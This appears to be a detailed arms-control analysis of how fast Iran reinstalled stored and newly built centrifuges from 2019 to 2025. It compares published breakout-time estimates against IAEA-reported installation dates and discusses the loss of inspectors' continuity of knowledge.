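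This record is better evidence for a minimum installation speed than for a maximum, because in 2012 Iran had to make or buy centrifuge parts under sanctions. The centrifuges stored in Hall B would already be finished and tested, with their pipework beside them. Nephew acknowledged that storage would remove this bottleneck and that Iran would hurry, but argued that inspectors could hardly miss 13,000 extra centrifuges. Detection would give other countries warning, but it wouldn't lengthen the time Iran would need.

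Allison and Samore also expected that Iran would have to reassemble the stored IR-1s and repair damaged ones, which they called "not a prohibitively lengthy task" but one that would take "weeks or even months". They added that Iran would be caught as soon as it broke the seals or started installing the machines. Kuperman replied that he had always meant an open breakout, in which Iran expels the inspectors, and that he too expected reinstallation to take "weeks" or "months". The two sides were closer on the speed of reinstallation than their tone suggests.

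Albright told the Senate that Iran might reinstall about 1,000 IR-2ms, and some IR-1s, in "several months", fast enough to bring the breakout time well below a year. The IR-2ms were less than a tenth of the machines Iran was to remove from the main plant, but JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank, estimates that one IR-2m has the enrichment capacity of 4.1 IR-1s. At that rate, the 1,008 IR-2ms would add over 4,100 SWU a year, nearly doubling the capacity the deal allowed.

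In Sharp's model, if Iran reinstalled all the IR-2ms in two months, as Kuperman supposed, it would finish in a little over six months instead of ten. Kuperman calculated a saving of only one month because he had already shortened the run to four months, and machines that take two months to install can't contribute much in that time.

Two months may be too short an estimate for reinstalling the stored IR-2ms. In 2013 Iran needed about six months to add 828 IR-2ms at Natanz. If it reinstalled the stored ones at that pace, the model gives a breakout time of seven and a half months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) gives a figure in between, seven months. It also says that Iran would likely reinstall the IR-2ms in any breakout and that the 12-month figure left them out.

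Nephew thus disagreed with Albright's institute about what the official one-year estimate included. Nephew wrote that the administration's reasoning included the time needed to reinstall stored machines, whereas the institute wrote that the estimate assumed Iran would reinstall no stored IR-2ms. They could both be right if officials allowed for the slow reinstallation of some IR-1s, as Sharp does, but no IR-2ms. The calculation was classified, so outsiders could not check. Either way, the IR-2ms were the weakest part of the one-year claim. They had never run on uranium at the main plant, so their output there was uncertain, but anyone planning a breakout would surely have started with them.

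### Salehi's 45 days

In July 2016 the Associated Press published details of Iran's long-term enrichment plan. Days later Salehi said that Iran could restore its pre-deal enrichment capacity within 45 days if the other governments broke the deal. Heinonen went further in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks*, judging it plausible that Iran could reinstall all the dismantled centrifuges and get them working in that time. He cited Iran's experience of making and installing more than 20,000 centrifuges.

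That experience makes the claim look doubtful. To reinstall the main plant's roughly 11,360 surplus machines in 45 days, Iran would have to install about 250 a day, twice its average rate when removing them. Over its two busiest years of installation, it had averaged 14 to 16 a day.

Iran would have to rebuild 66 cascades in a month and a half, or 44 a month. Sharp's 2015 scenario assumes two a month. Even the much faster installation of 2025 was about six a month, a rate that cuts the model's breakout time to four or five months. Well over half the stored machines had not been enriching uranium before the deal, and many of those would probably have needed passivation before they could start.

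If Heinonen had been right, storing the centrifuges would have added very little delay. The table shows the results of putting his forecast into Sharp's model, alongside the other forecasts. One column uses Sharp's quantities, and the other a full significant quantity and a starting stock of 300 kilograms of UF6. The times include part-months but exclude any reconfiguration, and each IR-2m counts as 4.1 IR-1s.

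| What Iran reinstalls | Months to a bomb's worth, Sharp's quantities | Months, corrected quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.3 | 13.1 |
| IR-1s, 340 a month (Sharp) | 8.3 | 10.1 |
| IR-1s, 500 a month (Iran's 2012–13 average) | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| IR-2ms only, at the 2013 pace | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| IR-2ms only, all within two months (Kuperman) | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Everything from the main plant within 45 days (Heinonen) | 3.2 | 3.9 |

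The breakout time stays above six months at any installation rate that Iran had reached or approached before the deal. It drops to three or four months only if Iran installs centrifuges more than fifteen times as fast as its best yearly average.

Salehi's actual claim was easier to meet. Going from 5,060 working IR-1s back to 9,156 required about 4,100 more SWU a year, almost exactly what the stored IR-2ms could provide. Iran could therefore have restored its capacity in 45 days by installing 22 IR-2ms a day and leaving all the surplus IR-1s in Hall B. That is almost five times the rate at which it installed IR-2ms in 2013, but it was probably still building them then, and by 2016 they were finished and stored in the next hall. The 45-day promise was ambitious and perhaps a bluff, but not absurd.

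Salehi also claimed in August 2017 that Iran could resume enriching uranium to 20% within five days, as RFE/RL's *Salehi Says Iran Could Resume Uranium Enrichment In Five Days* (2017) reported. Unlike the 45 days, this figure concerned the level of enrichment, which Iran could raise using centrifuges and low-enriched uranium that the deal had let it keep.

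## How Iran restored its enrichment, 2019 to 2021

Iran never stopped enriching uranium under the deal. It kept running its 5,060 permitted IR-1s at the main Natanz plant, and in February 2021 IAEA inspectors found them still enriching in the same 30 cascades. Iran was therefore adding centrifuges to a working plant that already had operators, uranium, and feed and withdrawal stations.

On 8 May 2019 Iran announced that it would stop observing some of the deal's limits. By the end of March 2021 it was using roughly as much enrichment capacity as it had in October 2015. That took almost 23 months, but Iran spent much of the time waiting between steps, and it added no centrifuges to the main plant until the autumn of 2020.

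The IAEA usually reports the date its inspectors confirmed a change, so Iran may have finished the work days or weeks earlier.

### Steps that needed no new equipment

Iran first broke two limits with the IR-1s it was already running. By 1 July 2019, 54 days after the May announcement, its stock of enriched uranium had passed the cap of 300 kilograms of UF6 (203 kilograms of uranium). *2016年以降のイラン国内の3つの濃縮施設の活動状況等* (核物質管理センター, 2021), a chronology that Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center compiled from IAEA reports, shows that Iran gave notice on 7 July that it would exceed the enrichment limit of 3.67%. The next day an automatic monitor at the plant confirmed that it had. Iran's operators put the level at about 4.5%.

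Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing, and in early November 2020 the IAEA counted 2,443 kilograms, twelve times the cap. At that point Iran had not yet fed uranium into any additional centrifuges at the main plant.

This larger stock probably did more to shorten Iran's breakout time than the centrifuges it reinstalled. According to The Iran Primer, the breakout time had fallen from twelve months to three or four by September 2020. Restarting Fordow and rebuilding two cascades at the pilot plant had helped. But in Sharp's model, 5,060 IR-1s alone would need only 2.4 months if they started with enough low-enriched uranium. After Iran had installed nearly 1,400 advanced centrifuges at the main plant in the spring of 2021, outside experts still put the breakout time at about three months.

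In April 2021, Iran also began enriching uranium to 60%. Before the deal, it had never gone much above 20%. The IAEA reported Iran's plan on 13 April, and four days later inspectors confirmed that two cascades at the pilot plant, one of IR-4s and one of IR-6s, were producing the 60% uranium.

### Restarting Fordow

The deal had left six IR-1 cascades at Fordow. Two were spinning without uranium, two were idle, and two were not connected to the uranium feed because Iran planned to use them to produce isotopes.

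Iran restarted them in that order. On 5 November 2019 it asked IAEA inspectors to come to the plant the next day. On that visit, they verified that Iran had brought a cylinder of natural UF6 from Natanz and connected it to the two spinning cascades for passivation. According to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center, Iran began enriching in them on 9 November. It was using the two previously idle cascades by 25 November and the two isotope cascades by 22 January 2020.

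The three pairs took 4, 20 and 78 days, counted from the letter of 5 November. We would expect this order if each degree of dismantling added some time, but the intervals themselves are weak evidence because Iran had no obvious reason to hurry. It may also have held back the last pair until after 5 January 2020, when it announced that it would no longer accept any operational limits on its nuclear programme.

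The six cascades held 1,044 centrifuges, so restarting them raised the number of IR-1s in use by about a fifth. Iran did not need to take any of these machines out of Hall B.

To enrich to 20% at Fordow, Iran needed some new connections, because it had removed the pipes between cascades. The IAEA reported on 1 January 2021 that Iran intended to enrich to 20%. On 4 January inspectors found the six cascades joined in three pairs, and Iran began feeding them uranium already enriched to up to 5%.

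Salehi's 2017 claim that Iran could do this within five days therefore held up, at least for the time between notice and first feed. But Iran's parliament had demanded the step a month earlier, so engineers could have prepared the pipes in December.

### Rebuilding two cascades at the pilot plant

In 2019, at the pilot plant, Iran reassembled full cascades for the first time since taking them apart under the deal. President Rouhani announced on 5 September that Iran would drop all the deal's limits on centrifuge research. In a letter three days later, Iran said it would reinstall the piping on research lines 4 and 5 (IAEA, 2019). Line 4 would hold 164 IR-4 centrifuges and line 5 would hold 164 IR-2ms. Preparations began the same day as the letter.

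By 25 September Iran was installing centrifuges on both lines. It had finished by 21 October, and on 30 October inspectors found both cascades accumulating enriched uranium. Iran thus needed at most 43 days to fit the pipes and install 328 centrifuges, and at most 52 days in total to get them enriching.

The first measured installation rate is nearly eight machines a day, averaged over the full 43 days, which include the time spent on pipework. If Iran installed almost all of the machines after 25 September, the rate was up to thirteen a day.

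Iran took the advanced centrifuges for these two lines out of storage, according to FDD's analysis. *Iran Commits New Breach of Fraying Nuclear Deal, Expands Enrichment* (Murphy, 2019) also describes the IR-4 and IR-2m cascades as ones that Iran had removed under the deal. The centrifuges had been in Hall B for more than three and a half years. The IAEA did not publish a failure count, so some may have failed on restarting, but storage clearly hadn't ruined them.

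Line 6, the next line along, shows how much the stored machines helped. On 25 September 2019 Iran also told the IAEA that it would install a cascade of 164 IR-6s there. It had no such cascade in storage, because before the deal it had tested the IR-6 only singly and in small groups. Iran repiped the line and put in the first 30 machines by 30 October, about as quickly as on the other two lines, but progress then slowed. Line 6 held 135 IR-6s in July 2020, 110 that November and 133 the following February, and inspectors did not report the full 164 until May 2021.

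Iran filled two cascades with stored machines in about six weeks, while line 6, which depended on new machines, took 20 months. Some of the delay may have been deliberate, since line 6 was a research cascade that Iran could use partly filled. An explosion in July 2020 also badly damaged the centre where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. Even so, the pipes and positions on line 6 were ready from the first month, and Iran lacked the centrifuges to fill them.

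### The first IR-2m cascade at the main plant

On 20 July 2020 Iran told the IAEA that it would move three cascades (the IR-4s, the IR-2ms and the IR-6s) from the pilot plant to the main plant. It later said it would install equivalent cascades at the main plant instead, and then went back to the original plan.

核物質管理センター records that in July inspectors had already seen the pipework for the three cascades in Hall B. Iran may have reused pipes stored there, but the inspectors did not report whether the pipework was old or new. By 2 September Iran had installed the headers and sub-headers at the main plant.

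Iran moved the centrifuges quickly once it decided to. The IAEA verified on 27 September that Iran had dismantled the IR-2m cascade on line 5 of the pilot plant, and on 11 October that it had installed an IR-2m cascade at the main plant. Iran took longer to connect the cascade, though the work itself may not have required the extra time. Inspectors found it connected to the feed and withdrawal stations on 9 November, still without uranium, and confirmed on 14 November that Iran had begun feeding uranium into it.

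This cascade took 117 days from the July letter to the first feed, but Iran reversed its plans during that time, so the total is a poor guide to how long the work requires. The two weeks between the inspections of 27 September and 11 October are a better guide. They suggest that mounting 174 centrifuges on prepared pipework takes only weeks, although Iran may have started dismantling the old cascade well before the first inspection.

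### Five more cascades in 140 days

Iran told the IAEA in a letter of 2 December 2020 that it intended to start installing three more cascades of IR-2ms at the main plant. In February it added another two. The table gives the dates for all the advanced centrifuges that Iran installed there up to April 2021. Each cascade had up to 174 machines.

| Cascade at the main plant | Announced | Installed by | Fed with uranium by |
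|---|---|---|---|
| IR-2m, first | 20 July 2020 | 11 October 2020 | 14 November 2020 |
| IR-2m, second | 2 December 2020 | 30 January 2021 | 30 January 2021 |
| IR-2m, third | 2 December 2020 | 21 February 2021 | 7 March 2021 |
| IR-2m, fourth | 2 December 2020 | 7 March 2021 | 31 March 2021 |
| IR-2m, fifth and sixth | 15 February 2021 | 21 April 2021 | Not dated |
| IR-4, first | 20 July 2020 | 21 February 2021 | 15 March 2021 |
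| IR-4, second | 15 March 2021 | 21 April 2021 | 24 May 2021 |

On 21 April 2021 the IAEA verified that Iran had installed six cascades with a total of up to 1,044 IR-2m centrifuges. Excluding the first cascade, Iran installed up to 870 centrifuges in the 140 days after the letter of 2 December, or about six a day.

The true number could be a little lower. An explosion had damaged the plant on 11 April, and Iran kept inspectors out of the area between the cascades for a time afterwards (IAEA, 2021).

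Six centrifuges a day is somewhat faster than the four or five IR-2ms a day that Iran installed in 2013, but much slower than the 22 a day that Salehi's 45-day promise would have required. Kuperman had assumed that Iran could reinstall 1,000 IR-2ms in two months, but Iran took nearly five months to install 870.

Installation also sped up over time, which the average doesn't show. Iran had completed only one of the five cascades after 59 days and two after 81, but three after 95. The overall pace then rose further because Iran was installing IR-4s at the same time. Between 7 March and 21 April, it finished the fifth IR-2m cascade and installed all of the sixth and, apparently, all of the second IR-4 cascade. That is 348 to 522 machines in 45 days, or roughly eight to twelve a day. Iran had installed machines at about the same rate at the pilot plant in 2019.

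After installing a cascade, Iran took a few more weeks to start enriching with it. Inspectors found the third cascade installed but empty on 21 February and in use on 7 March. They found the fourth installed but empty on 7 March, and Iran was feeding uranium into it by the end of the month. This step adds little to the total time for a program of several cascades, because Iran could prepare one cascade for uranium while it installed the next.

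By 31 March, Iran was using 5,060 IR-1s, 696 IR-2ms and 174 IR-4s at the main plant, according to IAEA figures quoted by Crisis Group. Comparing this with Iran's capacity before the deal requires an estimate of each model's output. Voûte and Lincy (2021), in *Beyond the IR-1*, put an IR-1 at about 0.8 SWU a year. *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2021) estimates 3.67 SWU for an IR-2m in a full cascade and 3.3 for an IR-4.

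At those values, the machines Iran was using at the main plant and Fordow could deliver about 8,000 SWU a year. The roughly 9,900 IR-1s it had been using in October 2015 could deliver about 7,900. Iran had therefore restored its working capacity 119 days after the letter of 2 December.

Iran had not, however, restored all of its installed capacity by April 2021. Counting every installed machine at the two plants, it had a little under 10,000 SWU a year, compared with about 18,000 in 2015. About half of its centrifuges had stood idle before the deal, so Iran had replaced the capacity it used to run while leaving most of its former reserve in storage.

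### Where the machines came from

Iran probably took the machines for most of the six IR-2m cascades out of Hall B, but the evidence is firm only for the first cascade.

The IAEA states that this cascade came from the pilot plant, where Iran had rebuilt it with stored machines in 2019. Most of its centrifuges had therefore moved from the pilot plant to Hall B, back to the pilot plant, and then to the main plant. At least ten must have come from somewhere else, since the pilot-plant cascade had 164 machines and the main-plant cascade had 174.

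Hall B certainly held enough IR-2ms for the rest. Before the deal, Iran had 1,008 at the main plant and, according to a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), another 164 at the pilot plant. The total was 1,172, and six cascades need 1,044.

Iran would also have struggled to make so many new centrifuges. The IR-2m has a bellows of maraging steel, a very strong alloy that sanctions made hard to buy, and the Institute for Science and International Security thinks this may have limited production. The institute describes the new IR-2m cascades as a "build-back", in contrast to a build-up of IR-4s and IR-6s. It also estimates that the loss of the assembly centre cut Iran's capacity from thousands of advanced centrifuges a year to several hundred. But Iran installed more than a thousand at the main plant in the 140 days after 2 December.

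The IAEA's remarks on new components support the same conclusion. In November 2020 and February 2021, the agency reported that Iran was using newly made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges that the deal did not allow. All the cascades it gave as examples were at the pilot plant.

Yet neither report mentions Iran moving IR-2ms from storage to the main plant. The February report says that Iran had withdrawn 97 IR-1s from storage to replace failed machines, and that all stored centrifuges and equipment "have remained under continuous Agency monitoring". That could mean that no IR-2ms had left storage, or only that inspectors were monitoring whatever was removed.

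Inspectors probably knew whether the centrifuges in the second and third cascades came from storage, because when Iran installed them, inspectors could still check the store and had the serial numbers of what was in it. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped giving the IAEA access to camera recordings and declarations of new rotors. The IAEA acknowledged that May that it had been unable since then to confirm that stored centrifuges were still in storage. Iran installed all or most of the fifth and sixth cascades, and part of the fourth, after 23 February. The institute wrote that the large and sudden deployment of advanced models raised questions about how, where and when Iran had made them.

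The IR-4s are clearer evidence that Iran built new centrifuges, because it had too few of them in storage. Before the deal Iran had one full cascade of 164. In late May 2021 it had up to 348 at the main plant and 140 more at the pilot plant, so around 300 must have been new, even if every old machine still worked.

### The IR-1s that stayed in storage

Iran left almost all its stored IR-1s in storage. Voûte and Lincy count thousands still there in August 2021. The institute's figures imply nearly 10,000 that November, since it estimated that Iran had 16,000 IR-1s in total and had installed 6,290.

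Iran planned to reuse some of the dismantled centrifuges. IAEA (2021) reports that in April 2021 Iran announced plans for six more cascades, with a total of 1,024 IR-1 centrifuges, at its main enrichment plant. By 25 August it had not begun to install them.

Iran had good reason to start with the IR-2ms. Each does the work of four or five IR-1s but takes up only one position in a cascade, so Iran got several times the enrichment for the same number of mounted machines and connected pipes. The Institute for Science and International Security points out that IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s could all use the cascade piping and the feed and withdrawal systems that Iran already had at Natanz and Fordow.

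Even if every IR-2m at the main plant came from Hall B, Iran had reinstalled less than a tenth of the centrifuges it had stored there, though these made up close to a third of the stored capacity. Nobody has seen how fast Iran could reinstall the rest, so the forecasts that it could bring back everything within 45 days remain untested, as do the forecasts that this would take years.

### Political time and technical time

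For most of this period, Iran was using its nuclear programme to press for the lifting of sanctions. It announced each step in advance, and its officials repeatedly said that every step was reversible. The Iran Primer calls the breaches up to November 2020 "largely incremental and calibrated". A government using its programme this way has reason to go slowly, because each step exerts more pressure while the government can still threaten another.

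The clearest sign is that Iran declared itself free of all operational limits on 5 January 2020 but did not announce any advanced centrifuges for the main plant until July, or feed uranium gas into one until November. Installation work cannot explain that delay, because Iran had rebuilt two advanced cascades in about six weeks in autumn 2019 and had around 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges in storage. The pandemic may account for some of it.

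Iran sped up its enrichment work at the end of 2020. Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading Iranian nuclear scientist, was assassinated on 27 November. On 1 December, according to The Iran Primer, parliament passed the "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests", a law demanding that the government resume enriching to 20% at once. The law also set production quotas and deadlines, and ended the additional inspections that Iran had accepted under the deal. The letter announcing three more IR-2m cascades followed a day later.

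In the nineteen months before the law, Iran installed two full cascades of stored advanced machines and moved one of them to another building. In the five months after the law, it installed five IR-2m cascades, finished one IR-4 cascade and added another.

Iran easily met the law's target for 20% uranium but missed its target for IR-6 centrifuges. The law required 120 kilograms of 20% uranium a year. By mid-June 2021 Iran said it had made 108 kilograms in about five months, more than twice the required rate, using IR-1s that had stayed in place at Fordow. The law also required 1,000 IR-6s by late 2021, but the Institute for Science and International Security's *Video Walk Through of Iran’s New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (2022) counts only about 545 by May 2022. Unlike the IR-1s, these machines had to be built, and sabotage had hit both the assembly centre and a component factory.

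How fast Iran brought existing centrifuges back into use depended mostly on its leaders' decisions, while factory capacity seems to have limited how fast it added new ones.

The 140 days are an upper bound on how long Iran needed to install 870 IR-2ms under the conditions it had, because it did not have to work at full speed and was also installing IR-4s for part of that time. At the eight to twelve machines a day that Iran reached in the spring of 2021, installing them would have taken about 70 to 110 days. A government in a hurry might have been faster still with more crews or longer shifts, but Iran's work in these years does not show by how much.

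The bound covers installation but excludes the preparation before it. Voûte and Lincy note that by August 2013 Iran had finished preparatory work at the main plant for twelve IR-2m cascades beyond the six it installed. The deal later let Iran leave the cables and control cabinets in the hall. Some of the new pipework was ready before Iran announced where it would go. Installing the same 870 centrifuges would have taken longer if Iran had stripped the hall as thoroughly as the emptied wing at Fordow.

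## Why later installation was faster and harder to track

In the summer of 2024 Iran installed about 1,740 IR-2m centrifuges at the main Natanz plant in 41 days, or 42 a day, compared with an average of six a day in the winter of 2020–21. By 2024 it had installed several times as many advanced centrifuges as it ever stored in Hall B, so only a small share could have come from there. Nobody outside Iran knew how many more it had, because inspectors could no longer monitor the store or the centrifuge factories.

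### The pace from 2022 to 2025

On 2 August 2022 Iran announced six more IR-2m cascades for the main plant, and inspectors saw that day that work on them had not begun (IAEA 2022). By 31 August Iran had started installing four of them and laid pipes for the other two, and it was still installing an IR-4 cascade it had begun earlier, according to the IAEA's report of 7 September. On 9 October inspectors found all seven cascades complete.

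Iran completed seven cascades between two reports a month apart, but it had already started five of them, so the work was slower than that interval suggests. Counted from 2 August, Iran installed six IR-2m cascades in 68 days, or about 15 machines a day. It announced three more on 4 October, and the IAEA found them complete on 1 November, a rate of about 19 machines a day.

Iran then slowed down. The main plant gained only 15 cascades in the next year and a half, and the number of advanced centrifuges did not change between February and May 2024, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024).

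The next burst of installation followed a resolution against Iran by the IAEA's board on 5 June 2024. Iran announced eight IR-6 cascades for Fordow, 18 IR-2m cascades for the main plant and one IR-6 cascade for the pilot plant. Diplomats quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Iran installs new uranium-enriching centrifuges* (2024) called the IR-6s a response to the resolution. Inspectors found two of the Fordow cascades in place within two days of Iran's notice, so Iran had probably started before giving it. They found four by 23 June and all eight by 26 August. On 14 July, Iran had only started on the first of the main plant's 18 cascades, but the IAEA counted ten finished on 24 August.

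The table gives the averages. The first three rows cover the main plant and the others all three plants.

| Period | Advanced cascades completed | Average a month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to April 2021 | 7 (one already begun) | 1.5 |
| August to October 2022 | 10 (one already begun) | 3.3 |
| November 2022 to May 2024 | 15 | Under 1 |
| Late May to late August 2024 | 19 | About 6 |
| Late August to late October 2024 | 6 | 2.8 |
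| Late October 2024 to mid-February 2025 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Mid-February to late May 2025 | 7 | 2.2 |

Sharp's breakout model in Strategic Simplicity uses an installation rate of six cascades a month, which the paper gives as Iran's pace in 2025. The IAEA's counts match that rate only for the summer of 2024. Iran installed two or three cascades a month in 2025 and averaged 3.5 a month over the year to late May 2025.

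Salehi's promise to restore Iran's capacity in 45 days would have required installing 22 IR-2ms a day. In the summer of 2024, Iran was installing almost twice that many, though this doesn't prove it could have kept the promise in 2016, when it had less practice. Heinonen's forecast for reinstalling all the stored centrifuges would have required about 250 a day, six times Iran's rate in 2024.

Iran did not always use the centrifuges it installed. It finished the eight Fordow cascades by August 2024 but first fed uranium into two of them on 5 December, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2024). In late May 2025, three were still waiting for passivation. *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) puts Iran's installed capacity in February 2025 at 58,800 SWU a year and the capacity in use at about 43,800.

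### More output from each machine

Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran’s Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, a brief for the advocacy institute JINSA, put the output of the IR-2m at 4.1 times that of an IR-1, the IR-4 at 3.7 times and the IR-6 at 5.8 times. The IR-6 figure is the least certain. Voûte and Lincy note that Iran claims 10 SWU a year for it, while Sharp infers about 6 from production at Fordow. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2022), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, lowered their estimate to 3.6 SWU a year, only four times the 0.9 they use for an IR-1.

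Even with the lower figure, Iran needed far fewer machines than before. At its summer 2024 pace, it could have installed enough IR-2ms in less than four weeks to replace the 24 IR-1 cascades it had stopped using at the main plant under the deal.

Better machines contributed more to the growth in capacity than faster installation did. In its best year before the deal, Iran installed about 16 IR-1s a day. In 2024 it installed 42 IR-2ms a day, which was 2.6 times as many machines, each with 4.1 times the output. Capacity therefore grew nearly eleven times as fast. By February 2025 Iran had about 20,600 centrifuges, not many more than before the deal, but roughly three times the installed capacity.

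IR-6s also take up less space than IR-1s for the same capacity, which matters especially at Fordow. Albright (2024), in *Iran’s Recent Increase in Enrichment Capacity at the Fordow Enrichment Plant*, calculated that the eight IR-6 cascades, about 1,400 machines, would raise the plant's capacity by a factor of about 3.6. To get the same increase from IR-1s, Iran would have needed at least 32 cascades, twice as many as Fordow held before the deal.

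### Practised crews and prepared halls

Iran has not published the size of its installation crews or their hours, so estimating the effect of practice means comparing similar jobs. At the main plant, Iran installed five IR-2m cascades in 140 days in 2020–21, six in 68 days in 2022 and ten in 41 days in 2024. Practice probably explains some of the speedup, but Iran also had political reasons to go slowly in 2020–21, and it may have used more people later.

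The repairs after the explosion of April 2021 also suggest how quickly the crews could install centrifuges. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, found that the number of IR-1 cascades in use at the main plant rose from 15 to 29 between late May and late August. They estimated that Iran had lost at least half of the centrifuges installed there, and concluded that it had enough spares to replace them. If Iran had to refill all 14 cascades that came back into use, it installed about 2,300 IR-1s in the four and a half months after the explosion, or about 17 a day.

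That would be the closest recorded case to a mass reinstallation of stored IR-1s. But Iran withheld the recordings that would show how many machines left Hall B, and some of the 14 cascades may have needed only repairs. By August 2022, Iran had also installed the six extra IR-1 cascades it had announced in April 2021, but it was unclear whether those machines were new or came from storage.

The role of preparation is easier to document. Shafaq News' *IAEA*, citing Reuters, reports that before June 2024 Iran had prepared the infrastructure for the eight new Fordow cascades and lacked only the machines. Iran installed these cascades in the wing it had emptied under the deal, where it had removed even the cables and mounting blocks. Iran had therefore undone the deal's most thorough dismantling before the period counted as installation began.

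Iran did the same at the main plant. Inspectors first saw new sub-headers in one section of Hall A in April 2024, and the IAEA found them finished on 29 October. Iran announced 18 IR-4 cascades in November, apparently for that section, and had completed 11 by late May 2025. The pipework for 18 cascades took about six months, or three cascades a month. That is half the rate at which Iran installed centrifuges in the summer of 2024, though it may not have been hurrying. If Iran had needed to start from a bare floor, the pipework could well have limited how fast it installed cascades.

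Iran never replaced the feed and withdrawal station that it had removed from the emptied Fordow wing. It told the IAEA in June 2024 that it would, but had not begun by 28 May 2025. Instead, it collected the wing's enriched uranium in a cylinder that also received depleted gas from the other wing. Iran still used five of the eight cascades without the station.

### New manufacture

Iran had stored little more than 1,300 advanced centrifuges under the deal. By February 2025 it had 13,355 installed, so about nine in ten were new.

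From late May 2021 to February 2025, the number of installed advanced centrifuges grew by around 260 a month, enough for 1.5 cascades. Iran must have made at least roughly that many a month on average, and more if many failed or it kept some in reserve. In the summer of 2024, it installed them at four times that rate. It had probably built up a stock of finished machines during the slow months before, although production may also have risen.

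Iran has claimed much larger production. According to Voûte and Lincy, in 2018 it announced a factory that could make rotors for up to 60 IR-6s a day, or ten cascades a month. In the following years, it never installed centrifuges at close to that rate over any long period. In 2022, after an attack on its workshop at Karaj, Iran moved the machines for making rotor tubes and bellows to the Natanz site. It was also building a larger assembly plant under a nearby mountain.

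Most of the installation after 2021 is therefore evidence about manufacturing and stockpiling, not about reusing dismantled equipment. But mounting a finished centrifuge on prepared pipework should take about the same work whether it comes from storage or a factory. The best available figure for that step is the 2024 rate of 42 centrifuges a day.

### What inspectors could no longer establish

The IAEA lost its record of the centrifuges in stages. After Iran restricted monitoring in February 2021, inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants regularly and count the installed centrifuges. Under a temporary arrangement, the agency's cameras at the store and the workshops kept running, but Iran held the recordings. The cameras needed new memory cards and batteries at least every three months. Iran let one servicing date pass in August 2021 before agreeing to the work in September.

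The June 2021 attack at Karaj destroyed one of four cameras and badly damaged another. When Iran handed over the remains, the destroyed camera's storage medium was missing. Albright and colleagues say the gap in the IAEA's knowledge of production there runs until January 2022.

In June 2022, after the IAEA's board censured it, Iran had inspectors remove all 27 cameras installed under the deal, along with other monitoring equipment. The cameras went into storage in Iran under IAEA seal. In September 2023 Iran also withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors.

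As a result, the IAEA could not tell whether the old centrifuges and pipes were still in storage, or how many of them Iran had used to replace broken ones. It also did not know how many rotors and bellows Iran had made, or how many finished centrifuges Iran held in reserve. The IAEA could still count only the installed machines, and its inspectors have had no access to some key plants since the June 2025 strikes, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog raises ‘proliferation’ fears over Iran sites*.

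The centrifuges Iran had in February 2021, plus those it has made since, should equal those now installed, in storage or broken. Inspectors can count the machines that Iran shows them, but for production and breakages they would have to rely on Iran's own records. They could not use those records to tell a hidden centrifuge from one that had broken or that Iran had never built. With some 13,000 advanced machines, a 5% error would be about 650 centrifuges, or nearly four cascades.

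The IAEA's assessments became more pessimistic over time. In September 2022 it wrote that even if Iran supplied complete and accurate records, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming its centrifuge inventory. Two months later it added that any new baseline would take considerable time to establish and would be uncertain, more so the longer the gap lasted. By November 2024 it had concluded that it could not restore continuity of knowledge about centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and it repeated this in May 2025.

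A new deal could let inspectors count the centrifuges again and track them from then on, but there would still be no footage from the period when cameras weren't recording. This gap is more serious because the newer models have a higher output. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso warn that Iran could build up a secret stock of advanced centrifuges, and that a hidden plant would need relatively few cascades to bring Iran's 60% enriched uranium to weapon grade.

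### What a second dismantlement would buy

In February 2022, when the United States and Iran seemed close to reviving the deal, Misztal and Ruhe estimated Iran's breakout time if it put its extra centrifuges back into storage. Iran would keep 5,060 IR-1s running and store about 1,860 advanced machines and 1,200 IR-1s. They also estimated the breakout time for the larger fleet Iran was planning.

| Step | Weeks, existing centrifuges | Weeks, planned centrifuges |
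|---|---|---|
| Reinstall stored equipment | 3 | 3 |
| Make about 590 kg of 3.67% uranium | 15 | 10 |
| Reconfigure the cascades | 2 | 2 |
| Make about 140 kg of 20% uranium | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Make about 28 kg of 90% uranium | 1.5 | 1 |
| Total | 26.2 | 19.2 |

They give the totals as 6.5 and 4.8 months, apparently counting four weeks to a month. In calendar months, the totals are about 6.0 and 4.4. The Obama administration had claimed a year for the original deal.

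Misztal and Ruhe allow three weeks to reinstall the centrifuges, which is too short. Iran would have to install almost 150 machines a day, and at its 2024 pace the advanced ones alone would take more than six weeks. But they also assume that Iran enriches no uranium during those weeks. It would have 5,060 IR-1s running and could start each new cascade when it was ready. The two assumptions roughly cancel out. If installation takes six weeks and enrichment continues throughout, the first two steps together still take about 18 weeks, plus perhaps a week for the delay in starting each cascade.

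Reinstalling the centrifuges is thus a small part of the breakout time. Iran would need most of that time to replace its enriched uranium, which the revived deal would also have removed.

Sharp's newer estimate assumes more new machines. If Iran starts from the 2015 limits and adds six cascades a month, with each centrifuge delivering 6 SWU a year, it needs four to five months. If a deal removes every centrifuge and all the enriched uranium, Iran needs six to seven months. Sharp concludes that even removing everything would provide less time than the 2015 deal did.

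That conclusion depends heavily on the installation rate. The table shows the modeled time to produce the 1,000 kilograms of 3.67% uranium needed for one bomb, at Sharp's rate and at slower rates. Enriching that uranium to 90% adds at most two months in each case. The 4 SWU in the lower rows is close to the average that Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso use for Iran's advanced machines.

| Cascades added a month | SWU a year per centrifuge | Months, from the 2015 limits | Months, from no centrifuges and no stock |
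|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Sharp) | 6 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
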